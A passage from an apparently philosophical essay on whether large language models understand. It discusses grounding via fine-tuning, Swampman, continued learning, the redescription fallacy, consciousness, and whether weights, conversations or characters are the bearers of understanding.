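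Mollo and Millière's answer in *The Vector Grounding Problem* relies on fine-tuning after pretraining. Fine-tuning a model on people's preferences favours internal states that contribute to accurate answers, so those states can acquire the function of representing the facts. Raters can reward only what they believe to be accurate, and some will share the popular error about the wall. But they can check an answer against an encyclopedia, while next-token loss involves no such check. More speculatively, Mollo and Millière suggest that pretraining alone might be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games.

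Mollo and Millière also deny that richer data would have the same effect. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. Its representation of the word "hammer" would be closely linked to how a hammer looks and how a hand moves. But like a language model, the network would only be continuing a record of other people's interactions with the world. They think that what training selected a state to do matters more than whether the data came from the senses or from text.

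Swampman, a physical duplicate of a man that formed by chance, is a problem for teleological theories. On these theories, his heart pumps but has no function, because it has no history of selection. His brain states also represent nothing, at least until he has had time to learn. The corresponding case for a network would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the trained weights. For 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, the odds against this are 2^(112 billion) to one. A network with these weights would produce the same French as the original, but none of its states would be about anything. Some people find that incredible and reject the theories. Others reply that our judgements about such improbable cases are weak evidence.

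The file in Dublin does not raise this difficulty, because a copied file can inherit the functions of the original. Similarly, a young toad's eye has a function before it has helped catch any flies, because the toad inherited it from ancestors whose eyes helped them catch flies.

Even if all this is right, it doesn't show that the network understands. The toad's state is about small, dark, moving objects, but the toad may understand very little about them. Mollo and Millière say they are not addressing whether the network understands. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what their kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. A fair answer is that it removes an obstacle to understanding, because a system whose states were about nothing could hardly understand the world.

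A model's connection to the world through its training may also be a matter of degree. Developers often train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", and Chen and colleagues ask whether the two differ in understanding because their connections to the world differ. If the student has the same abilities and internal organisation as the teacher, it is hard to see what it lacks. Often the student won't match the teacher in these ways, and training models repeatedly on other models' output can make them deteriorate irreversibly, which researchers call model collapse. But we can find these faults by testing the model, without adding a separate condition about its origin.

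### Being able to go on learning

A model that never improves may still understand, even though people who understand a subject can usually learn more about it. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but he still understood English. He could acquire some new motor skills, so the comparison to a model with fixed weights isn't exact. Requiring the ability to learn also has odd results for models. If developers deleted the only program that could train a model, the model would answer every question exactly as before, but by this requirement it would have stopped understanding them.

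A theory of Cameron Buckner's provides a better argument for the condition. On this theory, which Millière and Buckner mention as an alternative to selection history, what a representation is about depends on what the agent's own error-correction mechanisms would make it better at indicating over time. Suppose a child calls both dogs and foxes "dogs". If further experience would lead her to apply the idea only to dogs, it was about dogs all along. Swampman does well by this standard, because he would correct his mistakes just as Davidson would. A fixed network does badly, because nothing in it will ever adjust its weights. A defender of such networks could point to in-context learning, but that allows correction only for the length of a conversation.

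Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, proposes a less demanding standard, in which understanding involves sensitivity to error, responsiveness to reasons and the ability, in principle, to recognise one's own mistakes. None of this requires a lasting change in the model. A model that withdraws a wrong date when a user shows it a calendar has at least behaved as the standard requires. A model that gives way just as readily when the user is wrong has not, because it is responding to the disagreement rather than to reasons. Researchers can test for this by offering a model good and bad corrections, and the test seems more relevant to understanding than whether the model's weights will later change.

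### What "trained to predict tokens" leaves open

The redescription fallacy is a simpler appeal to a model's origin, the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner refer to a comparison with natural selection, which favours traits that help organisms leave more descendants. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that eyes don't see.

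The training objective shows which outputs the procedure rewards, and so why a base model might repeat a popular falsehood. Together with the data and the architecture, it may also limit what a network can come to represent. But it shows much less about how the trained network produces its outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world could be a means of predicting the next word.

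They cite experiments by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers only on the visible outputs of processes whose underlying states are hidden. As an example of such a process, suppose we can't see the weather but can see whether a neighbour carries an umbrella. She takes it on 90 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones, and before we see her, rain and dry weather are equally likely. If she has the umbrella, the probability of rain rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. After training, the networks' activations carried information about the probabilities of the hidden states, in the geometrical arrangement that theory predicts for an ideal observer. They also carried information about possible futures beyond the next token, which the training objective did not strictly require.

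Krzanowski notes that his description of models as optimising predictive accuracy concerns their training objective and does not deny that they have representational structure. But he comes close to the fallacy when he then says that a model lacks any representation of meaning and that statistical optimisation guides its output. His better argument is that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense, so fluency alone is no sign of meaning. That is true, but models trained on ordinary text can also tell someone how to descale a kettle, which a model trained on nonsense couldn't do, and this difference needs an explanation.

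People also make the opposite mistake of inferring understanding from the training objective. They argue that nobody could predict physics textbooks perfectly without understanding physics, so a model trained on those textbooks must understand it. But no model predicts them perfectly, and, as with the taxi networks, we can't tell from the objective or the score how a network reached that score. To conclude that a model does or doesn't understand physics, we have to examine the mechanisms that training produced, as Beckmann and Queloz do.

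### Understanding and experience

A model with the right history and mechanisms might still experience nothing, and some people think this alone rules out understanding. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers and cognitive scientists increasingly agree that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some of these researchers think consciousness depends on the fine-grained workings of living bodies. Others think a machine could be conscious but that transformers lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that sustain an internal state. If understanding requires consciousness, present models probably understand nothing, however well they do on other tests. In a survey by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), however, 67 per cent of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

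Chen and colleagues report that earlier philosophers tended to dismiss this requirement, but that some recent ones think understanding depends on conscious imagination. Someone may know that the sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth and still gain a much deeper understanding from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The sight certainly helps people, but much of what it conveys is a relation that a system could also calculate. The cube root of 1,300,000 is about 109, so the sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. If the ball is 22 centimetres across, the peppercorn should be about 2 millimetres across. A system that can work this out, and can say what would happen if the Earth were twice as wide, seems to have grasped the relation in size. The two sides disagree about whether seeing the ball and peppercorn adds understanding or only makes the same understanding more vivid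 and easier to reach.

Feeling that we understand something is poor evidence that we do. Most of us have followed a proof, felt we understood it all, and then failed the first exercise. We can also be conscious of symbols without understanding them. Krzanowski imagines someone carefully copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but only an Egyptologist would understand the signs. So consciousness is not enough for understanding. The example doesn't show that consciousness is unnecessary, and Krzanowski doesn't claim that it does.

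The claim that understanding requires experience is most plausible for feelings and for other people. The philosopher Stephen Turner says that when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, the mother means that the girl hasn't experienced love, not that she has the word wrong. Understanding grief plausibly requires experience too, if understanding a bereaved person means putting ourselves in their place.

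A system without experience could still understand much about grief in the intellectual sense. It might explain why a widower who coped well at the funeral falls apart in the supermarket three months later, or why a daughter feels relieved when a long illness ends and then feels guilty about the relief. If its answers changed sensibly with the details, it would grasp how the parts of grief depend on one another. The widower could agree with every word and still say that it doesn't understand, and he would probably be right in another sense of the word. Chen and colleagues mention research suggesting that people value expressions of empathy less once they know a machine produced them. This research concerns what people want from comfort, not whether the machine's account of their situation was accurate.

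Experience might also matter only as a cause of understanding. Perhaps nobody can form an adequate internal model of love without having felt it, but the understanding consists in the model, not the feeling. Chen and colleagues think this is the more likely role for experience, even if one is sympathetic to the idea that understanding requires it. Swampman has never lost anyone, but his brain is organised as Davidson's was, including whatever changes Davidson's experience of loss produced, so on this account he could understand grief at once. A language model has only what people have written about their losses, and it is an open question how much of the same organisation can be recovered from that.

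### The weights, the conversation and the character

These arguments all assume that we know which thing is supposed to understand. A user who says "it understood me" could mean the weights, the conversation or the character that seems to be speaking. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation and its memory, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has a genuine mind. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which employees' work memories are separate from their home memories, so that one body seems to house two people.

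Hardware is a poor candidate because the software can compute successive replies on different machines without the user noticing a break. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* takes a comparison from Chalmers with Amazon's shopping cart, which also runs on many computers. The post argues that virtual entities are as real as everyday ones, though in a different way, and contrasts them with Tolkien's Frodo, who can't respond to a reader. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of the interaction and leaves out experience. This gap is serious if we are asking whether there is someone there to talk to, but less so if we are asking where an ability or a piece of information is.

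A character can understand less than the model that produces it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a schoolboy who thinks that heavy things always fall faster. The boy says that a cannonball will land well before a marble, even in a vacuum. When the user asks the chatbot to drop the role and mark the boy's answer, it explains the mistake correctly. The boy doesn't understand falling objects, but the model playing him may. However, asking the chatbot to play a physics professor can't give it a principle that is missing from both its weights and the conversation.

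The weights are the natural candidate for what understands general subjects such as French or physics, because every conversation relies on them. The fact that a file on a disk computes nothing need not rule them out, since we also say that a sleeping translator understands French. The weights are a bad candidate for what understands a particular user. If a woman tells a chatbot about her mother's death and opens a new conversation the next day, a chatbot with no saved notes may suggest that she ring her mother for advice. The weights are the same on both days, and only the first conversation contained anything about her loss.
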